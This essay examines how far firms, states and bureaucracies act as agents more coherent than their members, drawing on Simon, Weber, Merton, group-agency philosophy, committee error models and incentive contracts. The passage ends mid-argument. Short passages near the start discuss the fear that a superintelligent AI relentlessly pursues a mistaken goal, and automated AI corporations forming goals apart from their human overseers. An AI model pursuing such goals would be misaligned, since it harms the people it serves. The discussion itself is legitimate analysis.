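# How far firms, states and bureaucracies act as agents more coherent than their members

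## What it means for an organization to act coherently

An organization is a lasting group of people with roles, rules and a way of taking decisions in its own name. Firms, states, armies, ministries and churches are organizations, but crowds are not. People often talk about organizations as if they had minds, saying that a company wants a larger market share or that a country fears its neighbour. Many economists and international relations scholars build models on the same assumption. Other social scientists see an organization as a set of people who bargain with one another and have no single aim. The two camps disagree about how coherent an organization's actions are and what makes them coherent.

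Individuals are poor at sticking to their aims. They reverse their preferences, forget their plans and judge similar cases differently from one day to the next. Yet organizations made up of these people design airliners and pay pensions to workers who joined the scheme forty years earlier. They manage this partly because they have many members, since no engineer could build an airliner alone. But size does not explain why one team's wing fits another team's fuselage, or why this year's drawings are consistent with last year's.

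Whether organizations can be more coherent than their members also matters to artificial intelligence researchers. A well-known fear about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly all cognitive work, is that it would relentlessly pursue a mistaken goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted that great intelligence brings such single-mindedness, because humans are the most intelligent animals known and their behaviour is "a hot mess". A small survey of how scientists judged intelligence and coherence was consistent with this doubt. But Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that internal rules may let organizations direct many people toward a more coherent goal than they could reach alone. If so, a collection of erratic AI models might still pursue a goal steadily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fully automated corporations as a possible case, with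 beliefs and goals distinct from those of the software workers inside them. Someone might design such a system, or it might grow out of a market in AI services.

### Coherence, capability and alignment

An agent is anything that forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. (Economists also use the word for someone hired to act for another, but "employee" or "manager" is clearer.) Coherence is how far an entity's choices fit one stable set of goals and beliefs, across its parts and over time. Capability is what the entity can achieve when it tries, whatever its goals and however consistent they are. Alignment is how far its goals and conduct match what those it should serve ask for, or what its written specification requires.

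An organization can easily be coherent, capable or aligned without being all three. A fringe party with two hundred members may campaign for the same land tax for sixty years and never win a seat, which makes it coherent but nearly powerless. A rich state may subsidize tobacco growers through one ministry and fund campaigns against smoking through another. It could do either very well, but it is incoherent because the two policies work against each other. A mining company that raises output every year, at every pit, by evading the safety code in its licence is coherent and capable but badly aligned with what its regulator asks for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the dangerous capabilities and the dangerous goals that emerge in groups of AI systems.

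Misalignment can come from too much coherence or too little. Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes an entity that narrowly pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no consistent goal, and compares the harm from the latter to industrial accidents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List describes such an accident, the 1987 sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody there had intended the sinking.

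An organization with low coherence can still achieve a lot. As a rough rule, Sohl-Dickstein treats an entity's effective capability as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an organization with ten times the resources of its rival and half the coherence still gets five times as much done.

### What incoherence costs

Suppose two departments of one government both exist to save lives. The first funds any project that costs up to 1 million dollars per life saved, and the second pays up to 10 million. If the government moves 10 million dollars from the second department's most expensive projects per life saved to projects just beyond the first department's limit, the second saves one fewer life and the first saves about ten more, a gain of about nine lives with no extra spending. In general, moving a sum M from a department that must spend c₂ to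 save one more life to a department that must spend c₁ yields M/c₁ − M/c₂ lives, and this gain disappears only when the two costs are equal. So even if each department follows its own limit faithfully, the two together save fewer lives than they could with the same budget.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on decision theory, uses the example of a hospital administrator with 100 million dollars to spend. If the administrator saves as many lives as the money allows, an observer can always describe the choices as putting a single price on a life, even if nobody in the hospital has such a price in mind. This assumes that only lives count, that all lives count equally, and that projects are small enough to fit the remaining budget.

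Spending can be inconsistent even without the assumption that all lives count equally. A government may decide that saving a child matters more than saving a pensioner, but it then needs a steady rate of exchange between them. In the essay's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained no oranges, however much she likes either fruit.

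Real governments seem to show gaps of this kind. *Resource allocation in public sector programmes* (Cubi-Molla, Mott and colleagues, 2023) found that departments of the same government valued life and health differently in their analyses, although they wanted similar outcomes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and found a median cost per year of life saved of 19,000 dollars in medicine, 48,000 in injury reduction and 2.8 million in the control of toxins. These figures come from economic analyses and do not by themselves show what any agency spent. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, Heinzerling objected that the follow-up work by Tengs and John Graham rested on contested moral judgments about whose life is worth saving. Heinzerling also rejected Graham's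 interpretation of the data as showing that federal regulation kills 60,000 Americans a year. The gap between medicine and toxin control is large enough to suggest waste, but some of it may reflect aims other than saving years of life.

Inconsistent preferences can also let an outsider repeatedly take money from whoever holds them. Suppose a ministry choosing a site for its headquarters prefers the north site to the east, the east to the south, and the south to the north. It holds the lease on the south site. A broker offers the east site in exchange for the south plus a fee of 100,000 dollars, and the ministry accepts because it prefers the east. For the same fee each time, the broker then swaps the east for the north and the north for the south. The ministry has the south site again but has lost 300,000 dollars, and the broker can repeat the trades. The ministry can have this circular preference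 even if none of its officials do. Three committees with different tastes could produce it between them, and so can majority voting among people whose own rankings are all consistent, as the impossibility theorems on voting make precise.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has not lost anything if they wanted a trip to Paris. A ministry might likewise value moving offices for its own sake. With enough freedom in choosing the goals, any behaviour fits some set of them, and calling an organization coherent becomes uninformative. A judgment about an organization's coherence therefore needs a statement of its goals from a source other than its behaviour, such as a statute, a budget or a published strategy, and that statement has to be simple enough for the organization's conduct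 to contradict it.

### Four tests

With that condition in place, one can look for coherence in four places.

1. The same-case test: the same case gets the same decision whoever handles it.
2. The trade-off test: departments that share a goal give up the same amount of one thing for another.
3. The time test: plans survive the passage of time, unless new information gives a reason to change them.
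4. The staff test: goals survive a change of staff.

An organization can pass some tests of coherence and fail others. Officials in the two departments described earlier may each apply their own department's limit without exception, so that each department passes the same-case test while the government as a whole fails the trade-off test. A firm under a strong-willed founder may do well on the first three tests but lose its direction when the founder dies.

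Failures of the same-case test are called noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this in AI models. They split a model's error into squared bias, which is the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, which is the part that differs between them. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. The same calculation works for a benefits office where the law entitles a claimant to 500 dollars. If every clerk awards 400, the squared bias is 10,000, the variance is zero and incoherence is 0. If half the clerks award 400 and half award 600, the average is right, the variance is 10,000 and incoherence is 1. The total error is the same in both offices, but the error in the office that always awards 400 is probably caused by a bad rule, and a better rule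 would fix it.

The ratio is a limited measure of coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, notes that a system with little scatter and even less bias scores as highly incoherent although it rarely errs, while a rock, or a broken model that always returns the same answer, scores as perfectly coherent. The ratio also requires a known right answer, whereas the same-case test can be run by giving two clerks the same file and comparing their results. A rock would pass that test too, which is one reason to ask separately whether an organization is an agent.

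### When an organization counts as an agent

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose joint work dominates this subject, set three conditions for an agent of any kind. It has representations, which are states that encode how things are, and motivations, which are states that encode how it would like things to be. It also has the capacity to act on its surroundings to satisfy its motivations in light of its representations. A firm's representations might be the accounts and forecasts its board has adopted, and its motivations might be its targets and budget. Its capacity to act might consist of its staff, plant and power to sign contracts. An organization that meets the three conditions in its own right is a group agent.

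A group needs more than one joint action to count as an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but they have no procedure for making further plans. Nothing about the group therefore determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation does have such a procedure, and Pettit holds that a body of this kind must be able to update its attitudes as circumstances vary, even when its personnel change. The staff test is therefore close to a condition of group agency, whereas the other tests measure how well a group agent performs.

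On List's account, an organization can be an agent even if its members fight over its direction for years, as long as an observer still has to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

An observer can treat a group as an agent without holding that it is one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by assuming it has beliefs and goals. On this view, if people can predict a group's behaviour this way, there is no further question about whether it is really an agent.

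In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turned the predictive approach into a measurement. To exclude things like rocks, they require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour in response to at least some changes in its circumstances. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total, and each country votes on how much to emit. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the outcome with every citizen as a separate player. They also trained a simpler model to predict that outcome, treating each country as a single player with one set of goals.

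The simpler model's accuracy depended on the voting rule. Under median voting, where the middle preference wins, its error was 88.6 percent lower than that of a baseline that ignored the change in preferences. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the error was 95 percent lower. When one citizen drawn at random dictated the result, the model did 9.3 percent worse than the baseline. The citizens were equally consistent under every rule, so these differences came from the rule. This is a proof of concept in a deliberately simple world, and the model may have failed under the random dictator partly because that rule is hard to learn.

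For List, being an agent means satisfying the three conditions, and predictive success is only good evidence that something does. The argument for taking that evidence at face value has two premises. First, social scientists cannot make sense of certain organizations without ascribing goals to them; a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested chooser better than any human being does. Second, if explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has the property, on the same grounds that physicists accept gravity.

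Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the three conditions but denies the first premise. List and Pettit rely on the fact that a group must sometimes adopt judgments that few or none of its members hold, which seems to require a separate mind. Moen replies that individuals still control the outcome, either by deciding which questions reach the agenda or by misreporting their views to steer the vote. Because people can almost always do this, Moen concludes that explaining the group's conduct requires citing their motives, and that a group agent is at most a useful fiction. Pettit had already rejected that position in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*.

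Moen's objection is strongest for small committees, where one skilled chair can shape everything. One way to test it is to replace the chair with someone who has different aims, while keeping the rules, evidence and stated goals the same. If the decisions change, the chair's aims predicted them better than the description of the group as an agent did. If they stay the same, that description predicted something the chair's aims did not. Moen could still answer that the new chair faced the same incentives as the old one, so the result would not settle whether the group really is an agent.

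## How hierarchy and rules can make decisions more consistent than the people who take them

If the rules and the evidence already settle a committee's decisions, replacing its chair doesn't change them. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1997) gave an influential account of how organizations achieve this consistency. He thought that a person acting alone could not be very rational, because people know only some of their options, foresee only some of the consequences and have little time to compare them. Simon called this bounded rationality, and Heukelom (2007), in *What Simon Says*, traced all of his scientific work back to it. An organization can work within these limits by giving each member a problem small enough to solve and making the solutions fit together.

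### Decision premises

Simon compared a decision to a manufactured product. Its raw materials are premises, the facts and values that somebody reasons from, and different people can supply them. When a firm decides whether to launch a product, engineers estimate the cost, marketing staff forecast the sales and lawyers look for patent problems. A manager can often combine their knowledge, which is easier to pool than physical skill. A foreman can seldom combine one worker's sharp eye with another's steady hand.

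Goals are premises too, and in a hierarchy the means chosen at one level becomes the goal of the level below. If a state's goal is to keep old people out of poverty, its parliament might choose as the means a public pension for everyone over 66 who has paid contributions for thirty years. Paying those people then becomes the goal of the pensions agency, whose directors set up regional offices and tell them to decide every claim within twenty working days. A regional manager has one team check ages and another check contributions. At the bottom, a clerk compares a birth certificate with the population register.

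The clerk has a goal (establish the claimant's age), facts (the register) and limits (accept only original certificates). Applying them requires no opinion about poverty, so two clerks who disagree bitterly about the welfare state can still give the same claimant the same answer. Supplying these premises therefore directly helps an organization pass the same-case test.

Hierarchy also makes different people's work fit together. Simon pointed out that if ten people build a boat and each follows a private plan, the boat will probably not be seaworthy, and they would do better to share even a mediocre design. A major contributes to a battle in the same way, by deciding where each machine gunner stands and what the objective is, while leaving the firing to the gunners.

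Superiors have several ways to shape the premises on which subordinates base their decisions. The most obvious is authority. In Simon's definition, subordinates accept authority when they act on a superior's decision without examining its merits. They do this only within a "zone of acceptance", and disobey orders that fall outside it. Training instead prepares people to reach the right decision without supervision. Loyalty narrows what they consider. Without it, a fire chief might feel free to weigh every human value, decide that the town needed parks more than fire engines, and turn the fire department into a recreation department.

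Past decisions also become premises for later ones. When an executive settles one contract, the decision affects how subordinates prepare later contracts and whether those contracts reach the executive at all. Simon thought this gradual effect on future decisions mattered more than the immediate one, and it helps an organization stay consistent over time.

Premises do less to help an organisation pass the trade-off test. Simon described a recreation department that wants to improve children's health, prevent delinquency and entertain adults. Its director may never compare these aims, but the budget will still give each some weight in practice. Nothing in this process makes one department's weights agree with another's. Loyalty makes agreement harder, because it leaves almost any department head unable to balance the department's needs against those of other departments. Simon's remedy was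 a central budget office whose staff belong to none of the competing departments.

*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay prompted by an interest in organizational dysfunction, argues that Simon was too confident about how rational organizations are. The criticism is partly fair, because Simon mostly explained how an organization could be more rational than its members, using illustrations such as the boat builders. These illustrations show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it works.

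### Offices, files and rules

Premises can guide an organization for decades only if they outlast the people who chose them. In *Bureaucracy* (1921), the German sociologist Max Weber described a form of administration that makes this possible. He used "bureaucracy" for private firms and churches as well as government departments, without the modern suggestion of waste.

Weber's first concern was the separation of an office from its holder. The office has fixed duties before anyone fills it, and when the holder leaves, a superior appoints someone else to the same duties. Its money and equipment belong to the organization, and the official keeps private letters and funds separate. Weber contrasted this with the great empires of the past, whose rulers gave important tasks to companions and court servants. Those assignments had no precise limits and lasted only as long as the matter at hand.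 Separating the office from its holder helps an organization pass the staff test, because the duties stay the same when the person changes.

Written files help an organisation stay consistent over time and from one official to the next. A new official can learn from the file what the previous one promised, to whom and on what grounds. A pension scheme could hardly work without such records, since the clerk who records a worker's first contribution has usually retired by the time the worker claims.

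Fixed competences, meaning stable limits on what each office may decide, help ensure that the same case gets the same decision. If only one office handles a type of claim, an applicant cannot try several until one approves it. Superiors supervise the lower offices and hear appeals against their decisions, but in Weber's model they may not simply take over the work. Appeals also make decisions more consistent, because cases that two lower offices have decided differently can reach one higher office that decides both.

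Weber's officials also work by general rules, which anyone with the right training can learn. If a law lets an agency regulate a matter by decree, the agency may issue a general regulation but not a separate command for each case. Under government by personal favour, by contrast, the answer depends on who is asking. General rules help a bureaucracy pass the same-case test, and also the time test for as long as nobody rewrites them.

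Only hierarchy does much to help an organization pass the trade-off test, because only someone above two departments has both the information and the power to shift money between them. Fixed competences make the test harder to pass, because two departments may set different limits on the cost of saving a life while each acts within its competence, and no official in either has the job of comparing the limits.

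In a longer extract in the anthology *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber made a stronger claim, that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to every other form of organization. He compared it to a machine competing with hand production. He contrasted it with unpaid local notables, who worked slowly and less uniformly because administration was a sideline, and with boards of equals, who lost time compromising between their views. He supported the claim with history but no measurements.

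Some of that history shows what happens when one of the features is missing. Rulers who could not pay regular salaries often let officials live off the taxes they collected, or keep whatever they raised above a fixed sum. Others sold offices, and in some states the practice lasted well into the nineteenth century. Buyers then owned their offices as property, and Weber observed that such arrangements made officials less subordinate to their superiors.

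No real ministry matches Weber's model completely. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) points out that Weber's readers, rather than Weber, turned the term into a synonym for traditional bureaucracy. The model is more useful as a checklist than as a description. For example, an organization with careful files but vaguely defined competences can be expected to keep its promises to old clients but treat similar new ones differently.

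### Routines as memory

Much of what an organization does is not written down. Levitt and March (1988) explained organizational learning through routines, which members change based on experience, mainly by comparing results with targets. A routine usually involves several people, with each person's step triggering the next person's. Hospital ward staff follow such sequences when shifts change, and a nurse who follows them well may be unable to write them down.

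In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan tested where people keep this knowledge. Pairs of people repeatedly played a card game that required them to coordinate their moves, and they developed interlocking patterns of play with the main characteristics of organizational routines. From the players' behaviour, Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that each partner stored a share of the routine in procedural memory, the fairly automatic memory people use to ride a bicycle. Egidi repeated the experiment in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1994) and stressed that each player had to discover subgoals as well as coordinate with the partner.

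Routines that people carry in their heads can survive after those people leave. In one laboratory experiment, groups of four chose by consensus between solving anagrams on red cards and anagrams on blue cards. Which colour paid better depended on the length of a pause that the experimenters fixed for the day. Every twelve minutes the experimenters replaced the longest-serving member with a newcomer, so the founders were all gone after four replacements, and they continued for ten to fifteen generations. Groups still developed lasting preferences, usually for the colour that paid better. Older members passed these on to newcomers through a mix of accurate information, myths and pressure.

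This is weaker evidence for memory than it looks, because the better colour kept giving better rewards and newcomers could have discovered that for themselves. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan avoided this problem in *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971). They taught the first members of three-person groups one of two strategies for a number game, which worked equally well but differed in difficulty. Groups that started with the easy strategy kept it after all the original members had gone, while groups that started with the hard one abandoned it. An arbitrary practice can therefore survive a complete change of members, at least if it is easy to follow.

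In both experiments, newcomers arrived one at a time and could learn from experienced colleagues. When a firm loses a whole department in a week, the replacements have no such colleagues and have to rely on the firm's files.

### Correcting errors with several reviewers

Shared premises, rules and routines can make people decide alike, but they may all decide wrongly. Hierarchies and committees can also reduce error, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out when they do in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. In their model, an organization must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. All its reviewers want the good ones, but their judgment is imperfect. Each reviewer passes a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂.

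Suppose n reviewers judge a project independently and it needs at least k approvals. The probability that it passes is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j approving reviewers out of n, and p is p₁ if the project is good and p₂ if it is bad.

Suppose each reviewer independently approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. If two reviewers must both approve a project, good projects pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and bad ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy, where a superior sees only what a subordinate has approved. If either reviewer's approval is enough, the probabilities are 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. They call this a polyarchy, as when an inventor can take a rejected idea to a second investor. Compared with a single reviewer,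 each arrangement reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Requiring a majority of three reviewers reduces both, since good projects then pass with a probability of about 0.90 and bad ones about 0.22.

Suppose an organization receives 100 proposals, half of them good. Each good project it accepts earns 1 million dollars and each bad one loses 1 million.

| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net gain before review costs | Reviews needed |
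|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 25.0 million | 100 |
| Both of two, in sequence | 0.64 | 0.09 | 27.5 million | 155 |
| Either of two, in sequence | 0.96 | 0.51 | 22.5 million | 145 |
| Majority of three | 0.90 | 0.22 | 34.0 million | 300 |

The hierarchy needs only 155 reviews because the second reviewer never sees the 45 proposals that the first rejects. The committee needs 300 because every member reads every proposal. Under majority rule, the committee earns 9 million dollars more than a single reviewer but needs 200 more reviews, so it is better only if a review costs less than 45,000 dollars. Sah and Stiglitz put this cost at the centre of their analysis. If reviews were free, an organization could make its errors as rare as it liked by adding reviewers. Requiring six approvals out of eleven would pass about 99 percent of the good projects and 8 percent of the bad.

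The best rule also depends on how much a bad project loses. Suppose the loss is 10 million dollars instead of 1 million, as it might be for an unsafe drug. Majority voting among the three now loses 63 million dollars on the 100 proposals, while requiring all three to approve gains 12 million, although it rejects almost half of the good projects. Long chains of approval therefore make sense where bad projects are common or disastrous.

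More review does not always make decisions more consistent. In a hypothetical case where two separate panels judge the same good project, they agree 68 percent of the time if each has one reviewer. If each panel has two reviewers who must both approve, agreement falls to 54 percent because the project's chance of passing is closer to 50 percent. With three reviewers deciding by majority, agreement rises to 81 percent. For a bad project, the corresponding figures are 58, 84 and 66 percent. Requiring a second approval therefore makes decisions more consistent for bad projects but less consistent for good ones, while majority voting among three reviewers improves consistency for both.

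These numbers hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If three reviewers always share one opinion, the majority is right as often as any one of them. If they share an opinion on half the proposals and judge the rest independently, a majority passes about 85 percent of the good projects and 26 percent of the bad ones, so roughly half of the improvement disappears. Copies of a single AI model, for example, might make the same errors.

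This puts the model in some tension with Simon and Weber. Common training, files and rules make officials decide alike, as the same-case test requires, but they also make officials err alike, so a second official catches fewer of the first one's mistakes. An organization can ease the tension by standardizing the goal and the rules while drawing its reviewers from different professions. An engineer and an accountant who both want a safe, affordable bridge will probably overlook different things.

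Reviewers may also behave differently when the arrangement changes. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) that an organization's structure influences the errors individuals make as well as how those errors combine. A junior official who knows that a superior will check everything may read less carefully. The 0.8 and 0.3 would then get worse as the organization added checks, and the formula would overstate their benefit.

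### Cases the rules did not foresee

An old complaint against rules is that they work badly in cases nobody foresaw. Weber admitted that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best, but he did not pursue the point. Cohen and Bacdayan similarly argued that people who have repeated a routine often enough automatically carry it over to situations where it does harm, and that they may have trouble noticing because the knowledge is procedural.

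Simon argued that a role supplies some of the premises of a decision and leaves the person to find out the facts and reason from them, rather than following a script. A mother, for example, has a role but speaks no set lines. An official who knows the purpose of a rule can therefore respond sensibly to some cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Training makes this safer, since better-trained subordinates need less supervision. Appeals also help, because they take unusual cases to somebody who can change the rule.

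Both answers reduce consistency somewhat. Officials who may use their judgment will use it differently, and how much they do so in practice is one of the main arguments for seeing organizations as coalitions. The rule is usually worth the bad decisions it sometimes produces in a pensions agency with millions of similar claims, but it is much less useful to a diplomatic service, which rarely meets the same case twice.

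### What gets lost between levels

Hierarchies also lose information. Simon remarked that official communications are very often lost between head office and the front line. If an instruction passes through six levels and each preserves nine-tenths of its content, only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, reaches the clerk. Reports going up lose content in the same way. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each reviewer studies a project at length but passes on only a single yes or no. They add that a listener almost never receives exactly the message the speaker intended.

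Simon would reply that a hierarchy is meant to lose some information on the way up. Information is now plentiful and attention is scarce, so a minister who received everything the clerks knew could not use it. A good hierarchy sends up what the decision needs, and when the relevant facts change quickly, it leaves decisions with the people who have them. Organizations can also create channels that bypass the hierarchy. Weber described how Persia's telegraph officials reported events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities. This works best for bad news that the intermediate levels have reasons to suppress, although somebody at the top must still find time to read it.

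Another weakness is how hierarchies choose managers. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in a model that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralized, because the ability of the person at the top affects appointments throughout the organization. The hierarchy that Weber relied on to fill vacancies can therefore make the staff test harder to pass. Examinations and fixed qualifications, which Weber also included, limit the damage by restricting whom a bad superior can appoint.

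### Officials who serve the rule instead of its purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton made the most serious objection in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Unlike unforeseen cases and lost messages, the problem he described arises when the hierarchy works as intended. Superiors need reliable officials, so they train them to follow the rules strictly and promote those who do. After some years the officials value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called the displacement of goals. This does little harm in ordinary cases, where following the rule also serves its purpose. In unusual cases the officials apply the rule against its purpose and believe they are right to do so.

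Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew for the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen applied for United States citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he travelled on an American-flagged ship as a valued member of an American expedition. The rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and Balchen's absence was good evidence of that attachment.

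Simon had noticed the same tendency in housekeeping agencies, the offices that handle purchasing or personnel for other departments. Their staff become so attached to standard procedures that they force them on the departments they are supposed to help. He responded that organizations succeed only if most employees, most of the time, think about the organization's goals when they decide. Reviewers should therefore ask whether an official took the shortest route to the goal, and training should teach a rule's purpose as well as its requirements. These measures would help, but they depend on superiors who still remember the purpose, and Merton's process can affect people who are rising through the ranks as well as those who stay at the bottom.

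Displaced goals are easy to miss because an agency that has them still shows most of the signs of coherence. The officials who turned Balchen away would have turned away the next polar explorer too, and their successors could have done the same after reading the file. Such an agency passes the same-case, time and staff tests while pursuing a goal other than the one set by its statute. To detect the problem, an inspector would have to look at unusual cases in which the rule and its purpose lead to different decisions, and check which one the officials follow.

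## How incentives and accounting direct people toward one goal, and how they misdirect them

Merton's officials had come to value the rules for their own sake, whereas economists usually start with employees who value neither the rules nor their purpose. In the principal-agent model, an employer (the principal) hires somebody (the agent) who wants to earn more, work less and avoid risk. The employer writes a contract that makes it in the employee's interest to do what the employer wants. If every contract in a firm worked this way, the firm could pursue one goal even though none of its members shared it.

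### The best bonus rate

An employer sees an employee's output, which depends partly on luck, but not the employee's effort. A simple contract pays a + b × output, where a is a fixed salary and b is the employee's share of each extra dollar of output. A higher b makes the employee work harder, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, and a cautious employee wants compensation for that. The economist Bengt Holmström derived the value of b that best balances these two effects in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016).

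Suppose output equals effort e plus a random error with variance s. Effort costs the employee ce²/2, so each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last. The variance of pay is b²s, and bearing it costs the employee rb²s/2, where r measures risk aversion. The employee's expected pay minus these costs is

a + be − ce²/2 − rb²s/2.

The employee adds effort until the bonus for one more unit, b, equals its cost, ce. Effort is therefore b/c. The employer expects to keep e − a − be. When the two sums are added, the salary and the bonus cancel, because one side pays what the other receives. The joint gain is

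e − ce²/2 − rb²s/2 = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s/2.

This is largest when 1/c − b/c − rbs = 0, which gives

b = 1/(1 + rcs).

The salary a only divides the gain between the two sides, and it must be high enough for the employee to take the job.

With r = 2, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the best rate is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The employee keeps half of each extra dollar and works half as hard as someone who kept all of it. If the unit is 1,000 dollars a month, the joint gain is 250 dollars. At b = 1 effort doubles, but the joint gain falls to zero because the burden of the extra effort and risk offsets the full value of the extra output. Better measurement justifies a stronger bonus. If s fell to 0.125, the best rate would rise to 0.8. The best rate is also lower for people who find extra effort harder, since they respond little to pay and would bear the risk for a small increase in output.

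A linear contract pays the same amount for every sale whenever it happens, so a salesperson gains nothing by moving sales between months. If the salesperson instead gets a lump sum for reaching a monthly target, it makes sense to hold sales back for next month when the target is still far off on the 28th or has already been reached.

Employers can also reduce the effect of luck on pay. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, a contract should include an additional measure only if it adds information about what the employee did. Comparing salespeople in the same market does this, because a recession hurts all of them and the comparison removes its effect. But basing pay on that comparison also gives them a reason not to help one another.

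### Money as a common unit

A firm needs a numerical measure of performance to calculate bonuses. A dynamite plant, a paint works and a sales office produce different things, and accounting makes them comparable by expressing what they use and produce in money. This helps a firm pass the trade-off test, while written rules help little. A head office that knows what each division earns on its capital can move money to the divisions where it earns more.

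Accounting directs people toward one goal mainly through capital accounts, budgets and return on investment. A capital account compares the value of what a firm owns at the beginning and end of a period. The difference, after adjusting for money the owners put in or took out, is profit. A budget sets how much each unit may spend to carry out a plan, and superiors can later compare that amount with what the unit spent. Return on investment is a unit's profit divided by the capital it uses.

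The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *Strategy and Structure* (1962), described how DuPont and General Motors built their management around such figures. Donaldson Brown, who worked in DuPont's finance department, split the return into two parts:

profit/capital = (profit/sales) × (sales/capital).

Suppose an explosives plant earns 1 million dollars on sales of 10 million, using 5 million of capital. Its margin is 10 percent, its capital turns over twice a year and its return is 20 percent. A paint works earns 2 million on the same sales but uses 20 million of capital, so its return is only 10 percent. The paint works has the larger profit and the higher margin, but it earns less on each dollar of capital because its capital turns over only once every two years. After General Motors nearly ran out of money in 1920, DuPont, a large shareholder, helped to reorganize it, and Brown moved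 there. Alfred Sloan's head office could then use the formula to compare Chevrolet with Cadillac without running either of them.

The same ratio misleads a manager whose career depends on it. Suppose the explosives plant could invest another 1 million dollars and earn 150,000 a year from it, while the firm can borrow at 10 percent. The firm would gain 50,000 dollars a year, but the plant's return would fall from 20 percent to about 19.2 percent (1.15 million dollars on 6 million), so its manager has a reason to turn the project down. Old equipment inflates the figure, because accountants generally value assets at what the firm originally paid, less depreciation. A worn-out plant can therefore show an excellent return because its recorded capital is so small.

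### Prices inside the firm

When one division of a firm supplies another, the firm records the sale at an internal price, called a transfer price. Suppose the first division makes a part for 40, the second spends 30 on finishing it and a customer pays 80. The firm earns 10. If the first division charges 60, perhaps because its accountants have added a share of the factory's rent, the second division's costs come to 90. Its manager refuses the order and the firm loses the 10, since it owes the rent either way. At a transfer price of 40, the second division's costs are 70 and its manager accepts. The manager reads the accounts correctly in both cases, so whether the firm makes the profitable sale depends only on the transfer price.

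Any price between 40 and 50 lets the sale go ahead, and at 45 each division earns 5. In general, though, the price should equal what the firm gives up by using the part internally. If an outside buyer would pay 60 and the factory cannot supply both, selling the part outside earns the firm 20, while finishing it earns 10. The internal price should then be 60, and the second division should refuse to buy.

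Head office seldom knows the cost of a part as well as the divisions do. A division that makes a part for 40 gains by claiming that it costs 48, because it then keeps a hidden profit of 8. If it claims 55, the firm loses the sale.

Holmström encountered this problem as a 23-year-old planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. The company had built a mathematical model of all its plants to guide investment, and Holmström's first task was to collect the data. Factory managers wanted to know which numbers would bring their own plants more money, and the data came in slowly. Holmström dropped the project and proposed that the factories compete for funds at a partly market-like price, which also failed. Holmström later concluded that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that accounting compares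 distant units well only if the people who supply the figures have no strong reason to distort them.

### Jobs with several tasks

The one-task model also does not easily explain why most employees receive fixed pay. Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by observing that most jobs contain several tasks, only some of which employers can measure. In such jobs, a bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

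Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and to divide them as the school asks. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, and the value of the teaching is the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on curiosity. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. If the school pays even a small bonus for test scores, only the hours on basic skills earn extra pay. A teacher who cares only about pay and effort might now work 45 hours, all on basic skills, which gives a value of 45 × 0 = 0.

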